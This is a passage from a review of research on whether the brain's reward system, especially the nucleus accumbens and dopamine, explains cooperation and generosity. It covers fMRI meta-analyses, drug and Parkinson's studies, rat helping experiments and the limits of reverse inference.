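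They conclude that their results refute the idea that the brain values helping and reward in a common currency, but their own caveats support a more modest conclusion. They acknowledge that helping and reward might overlap within individual people or neurons, that whether regions appear separate can depend on the threshold, and that maps would have provided more information. Their analysis shows that the published peaks do not establish an overlap. However, it had so little chance of detecting a modest accumbens response that it is only weak evidence against the result from the maps.

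### Three kinds of helping

A 2021 meta-analysis of 43 fMRI studies with 1,423 participants grouped the experiments by the features of their tasks rather than by whether the giving was altruistic or strategic. Four people coded each task for 13 features, such as whether the outcome depended on someone else's choice, whether the person who benefited was in distress and whether an equal split was possible. The researchers then measured how similar each pair of tasks was. If one task has six features, another has eight and they share five, their similarity is 2 × 5/(6 + 8), or 0.71. An algorithm used these scores to sort the studies into groups that were more similar to one another than to the rest.

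The sorting produced three groups of studies, which the researchers named cooperation, equity and altruism. Leaving out any one study still gave three groups, and only one study ever changed group. The researchers finished the sorting before they analysed the scans, although *Seeing and deciding to help*, a study of younger and older adults, describes it as based on patterns of brain activity.

| Group | Studies | Typical tasks | Striatal areas more active than for selfish choices |
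|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 19 | Prisoner's dilemma, trust and public goods games | Left ventral striatum, including the caudate |
| Equity | 10 | Dictator games that allow an equal split | Ventral striatum and caudate on both sides |
| Altruism | 14 | Charity donations, dictator games without an equal split | Right ventral striatum |

All three groups therefore involved the striatum, which supports the main result from Cutler and Campbell-Meiklejohn. But the only overlap between the active areas was four voxels shared by cooperation and equity, and cooperation and altruism shared none. The researchers regard this as evidence that cooperation and altruism are distinct processes. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because an effect can pass the threshold in one place and just miss it in another. With only 10 to 19 studies in each group, the exact position of a cluster may also shift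 by chance.

The direct comparisons between groups are more informative, and they contradict the 2019 results. No region was more active for cooperation than for altruism, so the stronger accumbens response to strategic giving did not reappear. The subgenual cingulate was active for cooperation, although Cutler and Campbell-Meiklejohn had linked it more closely to altruistic giving. The two analyses used different studies and grouped them differently. The later one put dictator games with an equal split in a separate group and included only comparisons with selfish choices. If the result depends on such decisions, it is too early to say that strategic giving produces a stronger accumbens response than altruistic giving.

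Trust games give some support to the idea that an expected return matters. *Norms and the Flexibility of Moral Action* reports that a 2017 analysis by Bellucci and others, which pooled studies of these games, found that the ventral striatum was likely to be active when people decided to trust a partner they would meet again, but not in single games. Investors hope to get money back even in a single game, so the difference suggests that the response depends on the prospect of a continuing relationship, which could be attractive for the money it brings, for the relationship itself or for both.

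### Broader reviews

The accumbens becomes less prominent when researchers pool a wider range of social behaviour. Bellucci, Camilleri and colleagues (2020), in *Neural signatures of prosocial behaviors*, combined activation peaks from 600 studies of prosocial behaviour, empathy and mentalizing (working out what other people think and feel). The dorsolateral and ventromedial prefrontal cortex and two parts of the cingulate cortex were consistently active in prosocial tasks, but the accumbens was not. One of the cingulate areas was also active in mentalizing tasks and the other in empathy tasks.

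Their prosocial tasks included some in which people only judged others' character or behaviour. Such judgements are unlikely to be rewarding in the way giving might be, so including them would dilute any accumbens response. A meta-analysis of 11 studies of children and adolescents also found no convergence in the striatum, but researchers usually recommend at least about 17 studies for this method.

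Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Neural signatures of cooperation enforcement and violation*, pooled peaks of brain activity across studies and argue that people cooperate mainly to avoid bad feelings. They think people feel disgust when they or others break cooperation, which supports inequity aversion rather than warm glow. But they inferred the disgust from the pattern of brain activity, and guilt at letting a partner down would fit that pattern as well as a dislike of unequal pay. People who cooperate to avoid guilt may also take pleasure in cooperating.

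The 2025 scoping review *The neurophysiological correlates of altruism* covers 45 studies, 32 of them using fMRI. A scoping review maps what researchers have studied without calculating a combined effect. The review lists 11 of the 32 fMRI studies under the accumbens or other parts of the striatum, and some of those entries are for weaker activity during altruistic choices or for activity during selfish ones.

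A count like this can't show how often the striatum responds to giving. Some of the other 21 studies may have missed a weak response or not reported on the region. The review also did not assess the quality of the studies or look for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results more readily than negative ones.

### Weaknesses that pooling cannot fix

Faults in individual studies carry over into a meta-analysis. Of the 36 studies in Cutler and Campbell-Meiklejohn's analysis, half had 24 participants or fewer, and 12 had fewer than 20. Nineteen used statistical thresholds that did not correct for the number of voxels tested.

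Small samples make true effects harder to find and increase the share of positive findings that are false. Button, Ioannidis and colleagues estimated in 2013 that a typical neuroscience study had only about a 21% chance of detecting a true effect. If 20 of every 100 effects tested were real, such studies would detect about four of them. At the usual 5% significance threshold, about four of the 80 effects that aren't real would also appear significant, so about half of the positive findings would be false.

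Correcting for multiple tests has not always prevented false positives. Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson showed in 2016 that common software for testing clusters of voxels could produce false positives in up to 70% of analyses, when the intended rate was 5%. False positives were most common with lenient thresholds for deciding which voxels could form a cluster.

Researchers also make many choices about how to clean, blur and model the data. In a 2020 study, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues had 70 teams analyse the same scans of 108 people who were deciding whether to accept gambles, and no two teams used the same procedure. Two of the nine hypotheses they tested were that activity in the ventral striatum would rise with the size of the possible gain, and only 23% and 33% of the teams found significant support for them. If teams disagree this much about the striatum's response to money, which is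 among the best-established findings in the field, single reports of its response to generosity deserve caution.

The same project also gave a reason to prefer maps. Many teams that disagreed about whether an effect was significant had similar maps before they applied their thresholds, and combining the teams' results showed considerable agreement about which regions were active. Much of the disagreement came from turning a continuous map into a yes or no answer.

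But researchers can pool only the data they can obtain. Cutler and Campbell-Meiklejohn obtained usable maps from 18 of the 35 altruistic studies they identified (51%) and 10 of the 45 strategic ones (22%). Even after adding studies for which only peak coordinates were available, they had data from fewer than half of the 80 studies. The 2021 analysis covered a larger share, 43 of 69 eligible studies (62%).

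Some teams may not have shared their maps because they had lost the files or were too busy to reply, which would not bias the pooled result. But teams with clearer findings may have been more willing to share, which would inflate it. Asking for maps reduces one kind of bias, because a map includes the regions where the original team found nothing, though it cannot recover unpublished experiments.

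Larger single studies are beginning to appear. In one, 269 people aged 9 to 15 or 19 to 20 could give money to caregivers, friends and strangers in the scanner. Activity in the ventral striatum increased when they gave to any of these recipients, at all ages studied. This supports the pooled result for costly giving, though it doesn't show what made the gifts rewarding. The preregistered study by Brandner and colleagues, with 91 people in its main test, found no evidence that a stronger accumbens response to another person's winnings was associated with more cooperation.

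Nobody appears to have published a large preregistered replication of either the 2002 cooperation experiments or the 2007 comparison of taxes and gifts. In the closest attempts for cooperation, Sun and colleagues scanned 25 women and found the striatal response to mutual cooperation only in games played for gains, and Thompson and colleagues, with 31 participants, did not find it. A study would need about 120 people to have a 90% chance of detecting a response of 0.4 standard deviations at *p* < 0.001.

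## Does changing the reward system change how people cooperate or give?

Pooled brain scans suggest that the nucleus accumbens is more active when people give than when they are selfish, but even a perfectly reliable difference would not show that this activity makes people give. The activity might help cause the choice, follow it as satisfaction at having decided well, or share a cause with it, such as how much the person likes the charity. Researchers can test the first possibility by altering the reward system and seeing whether behaviour changes. If volunteers receive a drug and a placebo in random order, any consistent difference in their behaviour is probably due to the drug.

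Most experiments of this kind alter dopamine. If dopamine supplies the reward that people get from helping others, raising it should make them give more and lowering it should make them give less. Few of the results fit that prediction.

### How the drugs work

Neurons release dopamine into the gaps between cells, where it acts on two families of receptors, the D1 family and the D2 family (which includes D3 and D4). In the striatum, a transporter protein soon pulls the dopamine back into the neuron that released it. The frontal cortex has few transporters, and an enzyme called COMT clears much of the dopamine there by breaking it down. Some D2 receptors sit on the dopamine neurons themselves and limit further release.

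| Drug | Single dose | Main action | Simple prediction for giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amisulpride | 400 mg | Blocks D2 and D3 receptors | Falls |
| Pramipexole | 0.35 mg | Stimulates D2 and D3 receptors | Rises |
| Tolcapone | 200 mg | Slows COMT, which raises dopamine mainly in the cortex | Rises |
| L-DOPA | 300 mg | Supplies the raw material for dopamine | Rises |

### Generosity in healthy volunteers

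Soutschek, Burke and colleagues (2017), in *The dopaminergic reward system underpins gender differences in social preferences*, gave people amisulpride or a placebo, then had them choose between money for themselves alone and money shared with someone else. According to *Neural reward system reflects individual value comparison strategy in cost-benefit decisions*, 56 volunteers, 27 of them women, took both the drug and the placebo, two weeks apart, without knowing which was which. On the drug, the women became more selfish, as the simple prediction implies, but the men shared more. Amstutz, Michelis and colleagues (2021), in *Reckless Generosity, Parkinson's Disease and Dopamine*, note that both effects appeared only when people shared with those closest to them.

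Soutschek and colleagues think the dopamine signal reflects the difference in value between the option a person prefers and the one they don't, so blocking dopamine would weaken whatever preference the person already has. This could work through a standard formula for choice, in which the chance of sharing is 1/(1 + e^(−λ*d*)), where *d* is how much more the person values sharing than keeping, and λ is how strongly that difference governs the choice. Suppose the drug halves λ and leaves *d* unchanged. A woman who shares 70% of the time (λ*d* = 0.85) would then share 60% of the time, and a man who shares 40% of the time (λ*d* = −0.41) would share 45% of the time.

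This explanation assumes that men lean towards keeping the money even when the other person is a close friend or relative, because the drug had its effect in that case. That assumption is doubtful, since people are usually most generous to those close to them.

A separate scanning experiment by the same team supports the idea of a sex difference. In women, the striatum was more active during prosocial choices than selfish ones, while men showed the reverse pattern. The University of Zurich's statement *The female brain reacts more strongly to prosocial behavior* reports that the men's response to the drug surprised the researchers, although their paper presents it as a prediction. If the result was unexpected, it needs independent replication more than a predicted one would. In the same statement, Soutschek warns against assuming that the difference is innate, since girls are praised for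 helping and their reward systems may learn to expect it.

Oroz Artigas, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancement in dopamine reduces generous behaviour in women*, tried the opposite kind of drug. Thirty women took pramipexole on one day and a placebo on another, and each time divided €5, €7 or €8 between themselves and people at different social distances (*D*), from the person closest to them (1) to a stranger (100). The team described each woman's choices with this formula:

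share given = *V*/(1 + *k*(*D* − 1))

Here *V* is the share she gives to the closest person, and *k* is how quickly her generosity declines with distance. Pramipexole lowered the average *V* from 0.752 to 0.723 (*p* = 0.034). It also seemed to lower *k*, from 0.166 to 0.127, though this could be chance (*p* = 0.061). With these average values, a woman would give someone at distance 10 about 30% of the money on placebo and 34% on the drug.

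The paper's title is therefore too strong. Across all social distances combined, the women did not give significantly less on pramipexole than on placebo (*p* = 0.707). Their giving did decline more slowly with social distance on the drug, which the team interprets as a sign of more even treatment of close friends and strangers.

Blocking D2 receptors and stimulating them both made women less generous to close friends and relatives. *Toward a Unifying Account of Dopamine's Role in Cost-Benefit Decision Making*, a review, suggests that giving might peak at a moderate level of dopamine. It also mentions that amisulpride may have acted mainly on the brake receptors and so raised dopamine release. According to *A process model account of the role of dopamine in intertemporal choice*, this happens at doses of 50 to 300 mg, not far below the 400 mg that Soutschek's volunteers took. Both ideas are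 plausible, but either could explain almost any result unless researchers know how much dopamine each person started with. Giving the same people several doses would be a better test.

L-DOPA has mostly made people more selfish. The same review lists one such result in men and another in men and women together, and reports that methylphenidate, a stimulant that also raises dopamine, had no significant effect on giving. Aquili and Lim (2025), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, describe an experiment in which people on L-DOPA offered others less money when the recipients had no way to respond. When recipients could pay to punish a low offer, the drug had no significant effect. Higher dopamine apparently made people more willing to keep the money when they couldn't be punished for it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that dopamine supplies the reward of giving.

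### Equal splits on tolcapone

In *Dopamine Modulates Egalitarian Behavior in Humans* (Sáez, Zhu and colleagues, 2015), 35 people took tolcapone on one occasion and a placebo on another. Each time, they divided tokens between themselves and an anonymous recipient. A token could be worth more to one of them than to the other, which let the experiment distinguish generosity from a dislike of unequal payoffs. Suppose each of 40 tokens is worth $1 if kept and $3 if given away. A person who dislikes inequality gives 10, which leaves both people with $30. A person who simply values the recipient's dollars at more than a third of their own gives all 40.

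The average gift was $48.03 on placebo and $45.66 on tolcapone, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.34). But the average gap between the two people's payoffs was smaller on tolcapone, at $80.16 compared with $87.08 on placebo (*p* < 0.01). The gap was smaller both when the giver had more and when the recipient had more.

The team fitted a model of inequity aversion like Fehr and Schmidt's. Tolcapone raised the dislike of being ahead, β, from 0.39 to 0.49 and the dislike of being behind, α, from 0.20 to 0.37 (the letters are as defined earlier; the paper swaps them). At the payoffs of the 2002 prisoner's dilemma, a person with the placebo weights should cooperate only if the partner is at least 90% likely to cooperate. With the tolcapone weights, the threshold is 82%. If these weights carried over to that game, tolcapone would make mutual cooperation a little easier without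 making anyone more generous.

*The role of oxytocin in delay of gratification and flexibility* reports that oxytocin, a hormone that affects social bonding, increased people's dislike of being ahead but did not change their dislike of being behind.

Tolcapone acts mostly on the cortex, so this experiment provides little evidence about the accumbens. It is still the clearest case of a dopamine drug changing how people treat others, and inequity aversion describes the change better than warm glow does.

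### Learning whom to trust

In repeated games, dopamine might affect cooperation by helping people learn which partners return it. *DAT1 Polymorphism Determines L-DOPA Effects on Learning about Others' Prosociality* (Eisenegger, Pedroni and colleagues, 2013) analysed data from 200 men who took L-DOPA or a placebo and then played 20 rounds of a trust game with one partner. Each man had 10 points a round and could send any number of them. The experimenters tripled what he sent, but it reached the partner only 80% of the time. The partner then either kept everything or returned two points for every one sent, which made their totals equal.

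If the partner repays with probability *p* whenever the points arrive, each point sent brings back 1.6*p* points on average, so sending points earns more than keeping them when *p* is above 5/8. Half of the men had a cooperative partner, who repaid in 14 of the 20 rounds, and would have earned the most, 280 points, by sending everything every time. The others had a selfish partner, who repaid in six rounds, and would have earned the most by sending nothing. The partners' choices came from an earlier session, so the men could not change them by being generous.

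The effect of L-DOPA depended on a gene for the dopamine transporter. Among men whose version probably gives them less dopamine in the striatum, those on L-DOPA earned 271 points with the cooperative partner and those on placebo earned 260. Among men with the other common version, who probably have more dopamine there, those on L-DOPA earned 249 points and those on placebo 266. Each point sent to the cooperative partner earned about 0.4 points, so men on L-DOPA sent roughly 1.3 more points per round than men on placebo in the first group and two fewer in the second.

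L-DOPA did not change how much the men sent in the first round, so it probably did not alter their initial trust. It also did not change their earnings with the selfish partner, which a general urge to send more would have reduced. Learning from good experiences is therefore a reasonable explanation, and it fits the prediction errors inferred from scans of cooperation games. But the gene groups were small, with 16 to 28 men in each, and both differences only just reached significance. Experimenters also can't assign genes at random, so men with different genotypes may have differed in other ways.

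Dopamine drugs can also change what people believe about a partner's motives. In *Dopamine manipulations modulate paranoid social inferences in healthy people*, volunteers took haloperidol, which blocks D2 receptors, and then judged partners who kept all the money instead of splitting it. They saw less harmful intent in those partners than they did on placebo. People who think better of an unfair partner might cooperate more even if they don't find cooperation more enjoyable.

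### Why drug effects are hard to interpret

A drug taken as a pill reaches the receptors it fits throughout the brain. *Striatal dopamine D2/D3 receptor regulation of human reward processing and behaviour* reports that amisulpride made people restless, gave them movement problems like those of Parkinson's disease and blunted their emotional expression. Their scores on a scale of motivation and pleasure did not change significantly. Someone who feels restless and emotionally flat may share less for reasons unrelated to the reward of sharing.

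Tolcapone also changes decisions that don't involve other people. According to *Cortical dopamine reduces the impact of motivational biases governing automated behaviour*, it weakens people's tendency to act when they might gain a reward and to hold back when they might be punished. The more equal splits that Sáez and colleagues found could therefore reflect more controlled choices in general.

As with the brain measures of generosity, a drop in giving could mean that people cared more about their own money or less about the other person's gain. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to vary each person's gain separately or add choices in which only one person can gain.

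### People with Parkinson's disease

In Parkinson's disease, the neurons that make dopamine die off, and patients take L-DOPA and related drugs to compensate. Talbot, Cutler and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine Boosts Motivation for Prosocial Effort in Parkinson's Disease*, tested 37 patients once after they took their usual medication and once after they skipped it overnight. In each of 150 choices, patients could rest for one credit or squeeze a handgrip at 30% to 70% of their full strength for two to ten credits. They earned credits for themselves in half of the choices and for an anonymous stranger in the other half.

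Patients worked more readily for themselves than for the stranger in both sessions, but medication narrowed the gap (*p* = 0.010). Looked at separately, neither how often they worked for themselves nor how often they worked for the stranger changed significantly. The averages suggest that the gap narrowed because patients worked more for the stranger, especially when the task was hard, but the data can't confirm this. Medication also had a larger effect in patients who were off it for their first session. The study had no placebo, so patients knew when they had taken their medicine and may have expected to feel more energetic.

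Talbot's team also tested 42 healthy people of similar age. Without medication, the patients were no less willing than the healthy group to work for a stranger. If the reward of helping depended strongly on dopamine, a disease that destroys dopamine neurons should have affected this willingness, although the study may have missed a small effect.

Some patients on dopamine drugs become ruinously generous. Amstutz and colleagues saw three such men at one hospital in Bern within 18 months. One, aged 49, gave more than 15,000 Swiss francs to three asylum seekers after his doctors raised his dose of ropinirole, which stimulates D2-type receptors. Another, a taxi driver on pramipexole, drove customers for free and lent some of them thousands of francs. The third gave about 2.9 million francs over four years to a massage therapist who kept asking him for money. Other doctors had described three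 patients who behaved similarly in 2010. In most cases the giving subsided after doctors lowered the dose or stopped the drug, although one man went on giving for another five months.

A general loss of restraint explains these cases better than a stronger reward for generosity. More stimulation of dopamine receptors went with more giving, which fits the simple prediction, but the men did not describe much pleasure in it. The taxi driver said he had not wanted to lend the money and could not refuse. The massage therapist's client felt sorry for her at first, and later kept paying in the hope of getting his money back, which Amstutz and colleagues compare to a gambler chasing losses. All three men also had unusually high spirits while on the drug, and two had developed other compulsive behaviour, including binge eating and reckless speculation on the stock market.

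The cases also show that a single dose may reveal little about lasting changes. The 2010 patients took 3 or 6 mg of pramipexole every day, while the women in the laboratory took one dose of 0.35 mg. Such problems usually develop over months, as the reward system becomes more sensitive to the drug.

### Measuring dopamine during bargaining

Surgeons implant electrodes deep in the brains of some patients while they are awake, which lets researchers measure dopamine directly. Batten, Bang and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine and serotonin in human substantia nigra track social context*, did this in four people with Parkinson's disease as they accepted or rejected splits of $20 in the ultimatum game, where a rejection leaves both players with nothing. The patients believed that people had made half of the offers and a computer the other half, but a program set all of them, at between $1 and $9.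 The team took ten readings a second in the substantia nigra, a midbrain region that contains many of the brain's dopamine neurons.

The patients accepted 75% of the computer's offers and only 50% of the supposedly human ones. Their overall dopamine levels were higher with the human partners, but did not depend on whether they accepted or rejected an offer. Higher dopamine therefore accompanied a social setting in which the patients were less willing to agree. Part of the difference may have come from novelty, since every human proposer had a new name and picture while the computer always looked the same.

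Brief changes in dopamine tracked the difference between one offer and the next. A $6 offer tended to raise dopamine after a $3 offer and lower it after a $9 offer, regardless of who seemed to be making it. Serotonin, another chemical messenger, tracked the size of the current offer. The dopamine pattern resembles a reward prediction error. It is more direct evidence than any scan, but it comes from four people with a disease of the dopamine system and from a site outside the accumbens.

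*Single neurons in the human substantia nigra encode social learning signals* (Davis, Perl and colleagues, preprint, September 2026) describes recordings from individual neurons during the same kind of game. Neurons that were probably dopamine neurons responded to whether an offer was better or worse than the player had come to regard as normal, and the response was stronger with human partners than with computers. Neurons in the globus pallidus, a neighbouring structure, showed no significant effect. Both experiments connect dopamine with judging how other people behave, but the players were deciding whether to accept an offer, and neither measured dopamine while anyone gave money away.

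### Rats that free a trapped companion

Researchers can control the accumbens much more precisely in animals. In one test, a rat can open a door to free another rat trapped in a tube. Rats learn to free their cagemates, but adults seldom free strangers of another strain. Kantor, Ruzal and Ben-Ami Bartal (2025), in *Mapping brain-wide activity networks*, reanalysed the brains of rats from such an experiment, counting cells that contained c-Fos, a protein that neurons make after they have been active. They confirmed an earlier finding that activity in the accumbens and connected regions was specifically associated with helping. But the rats spent the rest of the hour-long session together after the door opened, so the accumbens might have been responding to the prospect of company.

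Ruzal, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating neural circuits of social and prosocial reward in rat helping behavior*, prevented contact between the two animals by putting a clear wall between them, so that the freed rat came out on the far side. Five of eight rats learned to free a cagemate and four of eight learned to free a stranger, while none of eight opened an empty tube. In a second strain, 31 of 56 became regular helpers. The more often a rat had opened the door, the more likely it was to open it again, even though doing so took the other animal further away. Something about the release was reinforcing, perhaps relief from the trapped rat's distress as much as concern for its welfare.

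The accumbens was no more active in these rats than in rats that had not taken the test. But the team locked the door for the final session before examining the brains, so the c-Fos measure reflects an hour spent near a trapped rat that could not be freed, and would miss any reward from the release itself. Among about a dozen rats, activity in the accumbens shell, its outer part, was higher in those that had helped more often (*r* = 0.64). However, the team had tested all the helpers in this analysis with cagemates and all but two of the non-helpers with strangers, so the link may reflect familiarity more than helping.

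The team then used a virus to add an artificial receptor to neurons in the accumbens, so that a drug could quieten them. They tested this only in the ordinary setup, where the rats stayed together afterwards, and not with the dividing wall. Seven rats that already reliably opened the door kept doing so under the drug, and sniffed and followed the freed rat about as much as before. Eight other rats got the drug on the first, third and fifth days of training. Five of them still learned to open the door, but on the third day they sniffed and followed the freed rat less than on the second. The team also stimulated the accumbens in a separate group, which helped no more than usual.

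Ruzal and colleagues conclude that the accumbens supports friendly contact but is not necessary for helping. This conclusion is reasonable for trained rats, although an animal may keep up a habit for several days after it stops being rewarding. The evidence is weaker for rats learning to help, because the drug was present on only three of the first 12 days and they could learn normally on the others. These rats also had no injection on the day used for comparison, so the stress of the injection may explain some of the drop in sniffing. The groups were also so small that the team could have missed a considerable effect of the drug on helping.

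### Stimulating the cortex

Doctors can't silence a healthy person's accumbens, and strokes or tumours rarely damage it alone, so there is very little lesion evidence on its role in giving. Magnetic pulses and weak electric currents applied through the scalp change activity near the brain's surface, so researchers can use them to test the cortical areas that scans link to generous choices.

The most recent of these experiments concern the temporo-parietal junction, which researchers associate with considering other people's perspectives. *Causal roles of prefrontal and temporo-parietal theta oscillations for inequity aversion* reports that applying a slow alternating current over this area and over the side of the prefrontal cortex altered different aspects of people's dislike of unequal splits. In *Distinct role of the right temporoparietal junction in advantageous and disadvantageous inequity*,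 Wu, Cai and colleagues (2023) applied a steady current to the right temporo-parietal junction and found that the area's role differed depending on whether a split favoured the person or someone else.

In *Role of the prefrontal cortex in prosocial and self-maximization motivations*, researchers applied magnetic pulses to the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex in a pattern that usually reduces activity temporarily. People then gave more in a dictator game than after pulses to a visual area. They did not give more in a "generosity game", where the giver's own payment is normally fixed. The pulses therefore seem to have reduced people's attachment to their own money without increasing their pleasure in other people's gains. The result also complicates the common view that this area restrains selfish impulses, since reducing its activity should then have made people less generous.

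In an older experiment, *Whether Modulating the Activity of the Temporalparietal Junction Alters Distribution Decisions*, stimulating the temporo-parietal junction changed how people divided money when they knew which share would be theirs. It had no effect when they divided money between other people or did not know which share they would get. Stimulation can therefore change how people weigh their own interests against others' without changing what they think is fair.

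## What does a reward response reveal about a person's motives?

Researchers can use drugs and brain stimulation to test whether part of the brain affects how much people give, but they base claims about why people give mostly on scans. Usually, a researcher sees extra activity in the nucleus accumbens when people cooperate or donate, concludes that they find it rewarding, and then concludes that they do it to get the reward. Either conclusion can be wrong even if the other is right, because the accumbens may respond to something besides reward, and people who enjoy giving may have other reasons for doing it.

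### From brain activity to reward

Inferring reward from activity in the accumbens is a reverse inference, a kind of reasoning that Poldrack (2006) evaluated in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* Scans show that the accumbens often responds when people receive rewards, but it may also respond when they don't. Its activity is therefore some evidence of reward but not proof, and it is stronger evidence if the accumbens rarely responds to other things.

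Bayes' rule gives the strength of the evidence:

odds of reward after the scan = odds before the scan × (chance of activity with reward ÷ chance of activity without reward)

The ratio in brackets is the Bayes factor. The table shows how it changes two starting beliefs, using percentages made up for illustration.

| Region active in reward tasks | Region active in other tasks | Bayes factor | Chance of reward, starting from 50% | Chance of reward, starting from 20% |
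|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 4 | 80% | 50% |
| 20% | 10% | 2 | 67% | 33% |
| 40% | 40% | 1 | 50% | 20% |

In the bottom row the region responds often to reward and tells the researcher nothing, because it responds just as often to everything else.

Poldrack used BrainMap, a database of published scans, to estimate a Bayes factor for Broca's area, a part of the frontal lobe that researchers associate with language. The area was active in 166 of 869 language comparisons (19%) and 199 of 2,353 others (8%). That gives a factor of 2.3, so activity there would raise a 50% belief that a task involves language to 69%. The factor was 4.5 when Poldrack searched a cube 4 millimetres wide and 1.7 when the cube was 40 millimetres wide, so the size of the region matters for a structure as small as the accumbens.

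A 2010 analysis applied the method to the accumbens and got a much better result. The region was active in 27 of 68 studies with a reward task (40%) and in 59 of 1,283 without one (4.6%). The Bayes factor is about 9, enough to raise a 50% belief that a task involves reward to 90%. However, 59 of the 86 studies with accumbens activity had no reward task. Only 5% of all studies in the database had one, so a researcher who knew nothing else about a task should start from a belief of 5%, which accumbens activity would raise to 31%. The analysts warned that their assumptions were generous, since journals favour positive results and researchers define reward in different ways.

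Even a factor of 9 is less useful for interpreting cooperation than it looks, because players in the prisoner's dilemma are winning money and nobody doubts that some reward is involved. The question is whether cooperating is rewarding beyond the money, the prospect of more money and the pleasant surprise of winning it. All three can activate the accumbens, so even a region that responded only to reward would not show which reward caused the response. Inferring reward from brain activity is more informative when a charity gains and the person gets nothing, because it is then unclear whether the person finds anything rewarding.

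Florian Hutzler proposed a partial remedy, calculating the probabilities within a single type of task. A region that responds to many things across all of psychology may respond to only one of them in a particular task. Poldrack (2013), in *Is reverse inference a fallacy?*, accepted the analysis but replied that researchers almost always make reverse inferences about tasks where they don't know what to expect. Giving is a good example. To use Hutzler's method, researchers would need many scans of people giving, along with independent evidence of which people found it rewarding. Ratings of satisfaction could supply that evidence, but the conclusion would then depend largely on the ratings. Poldrack also objected to the phrase "reverse inference fallacy", because his 2006 paper had said the reasoning can be useful for discovering hypotheses.

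Calzavarini and Cevolani (2022), in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, distinguish a weak use of reverse inference, which suggests hypotheses to test, from a strong use, which treats the best available explanation as established. They illustrate the strong use with a dispute about the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex. In 2015 Matthew Lieberman and Naomi Eisenberger searched NeuroSynth, an automated database that now covers more than 14,000 studies, and concluded that activity in this region reliably indicates pain. Tal Yarkoni, who created the database, objected that they had compared pain with only three other groups of terms and had ranked the explanations by the strength of the statistical evidence for each association instead of by probability. The same mistake is possible with the accumbens, because "reward" may be the best single label for it and still be the wrong explanation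 in a given experiment.

By this standard, the 2002 study of cooperation made a weak inference, because Rilling and colleagues offered the reward interpretation as a hypothesis. The press release turned it into a strong inference. The philosophers Guillermo Del Pinal and Marco Nathan argue for an intermediate use, in which reverse inference helps researchers choose between psychological theories they already have. This works only if the theories predict different brain activity, so comparing all four outcomes of the prisoner's dilemma was more useful than finding that mutual cooperation activated the striatum.

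Researchers can also improve the inference by looking at a pattern of activity across the whole brain. Speer, Keysers and colleagues (2022), in *A multivariate brain signature for reward*, trained a statistical model on 39 people who won or lost €5 in a reaction-time task. The model calculates a reward score as a weighted sum of the signal in every voxel. It distinguished wins from losses 92% of the time in these people and in 12 others scanned elsewhere, and 73% of the time in 1,084 people who played a gambling game. Its scores did not differ between disgusting and neutral outcomes, so it was not just detecting strong emotion.

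None of these tests involved giving or cooperating. If researchers applied the model to brain scans of people donating, a high score when only the charity gained would be better evidence of reward than activity in the accumbens alone. But a low score would be hard to interpret, because the model was trained on monetary rewards and might not detect a reward that feels different.

### Punishing cheats and enjoying a rival's losses

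The striatum also responds when people hurt others. In *The Neural Basis of Altruistic Punishment*, De Quervain, Fischbacher and colleagues (2004) used positron emission tomography to scan men who had just been cheated. Each man could send 10 units of money to a partner. The experimenters quadrupled the amount, and the partner could then return half of his total or keep it all. If the partner kept it all, the man had a minute to decide whether to punish him with up to 20 points.

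| Condition | Cost per point to the punisher | Loss per point to the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Partner chose to cheat, punishment costly | 1 unit | 2 units |
| Partner chose to cheat, punishment free | Nothing | 2 units |
| Partner chose to cheat, punishment symbolic | Nothing | Nothing |
| A random device made the decision, punishment costly | 1 unit | 2 units |

Twelve of the 14 men analysed paid to punish a partner who had chosen to cheat, and all 14 punished when punishing was free. Only three punished when a random device had made the partner's choice. The caudate was more active when the men wanted to punish and could do real harm than when the punishment was symbolic or the partner was not to blame.

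Poldrack used this study as an example of reverse inference, but the inference is fairly strong. The men said they wanted to punish and most of them paid to do it, so there was good reason to expect satisfaction before looking at the scans. The team also tried to find out whether the caudate responded to the punishment itself or to the satisfaction the men expected from it. Eleven men imposed the maximum punishment when it was free, so differences in their caudate activity could not come from differences in how severely they punished. Those with more activity also spent more on punishment when it was costly. This fits the idea that the caudate responds to expected satisfaction, though it is a correlation among 11 people.

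De Quervain and colleagues call punishing a cheat altruistic because it can benefit the cheat's future partners. The striatum also responds to pleasures that benefit nobody. In *When Your Gain Is My Pain and Your Pain Is My Gain* (2009), people read about others who were better or worse off than they were, and the striatum responded more strongly when misfortune struck someone they envied. *Insights From fMRI Studies Into Ingroup Bias*, a review, describes a study of keen baseball fans who reported pleasure, and had more activity in the striatum, when a rival team failed, even against a team they had no feelings about. In *The envious brain*, people who lost money in a game of chance felt joy if another player had lost more, and activity in the ventral striatum followed the same pattern.

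A reward response to another person's outcome does not show goodwill, because it can accompany revenge or gloating as well as helping. In one brain-scanning experiment, people who saw someone make an unfair offer could either help the victim or punish the offender, and both choices activated the striatum on both sides of the brain. Researchers can tell these motives apart only by what happened and to whom, which they know without the scan.

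### Wanting, liking and a common scale

Reward has at least two parts, which the psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson call wanting and liking. Liking is pleasure in having something, and wanting is the pull towards it. The two usually go together, but dopamine is tied more closely to wanting. Rats that have lost nearly all the dopamine in their accumbens stop seeking food and starve unless fed, yet they still lick their lips as usual when they taste a sweet solution. Drugs that act on opioid receptors in small parts of the accumbens can increase these signs of pleasure. Wanting and liking therefore both involve the accumbens, and fMRI voxels are too large to separate them.

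The distinction between wanting and liking matters because a warm glow is supposed to be a feeling. An accumbens response before a gift might show that the person feels drawn to give, without showing that giving feels good. *Better you lose than I do* reports that, in a competitive game, the ventral striatum responded both when players won money and when they avoided a loss that their opponent then had to bear. The researchers similarly suggest that this response may reflect motivational pull. Some people on dopamine drugs give compulsively but take little pleasure in it, which is another reason to keep wanting and liking separate.

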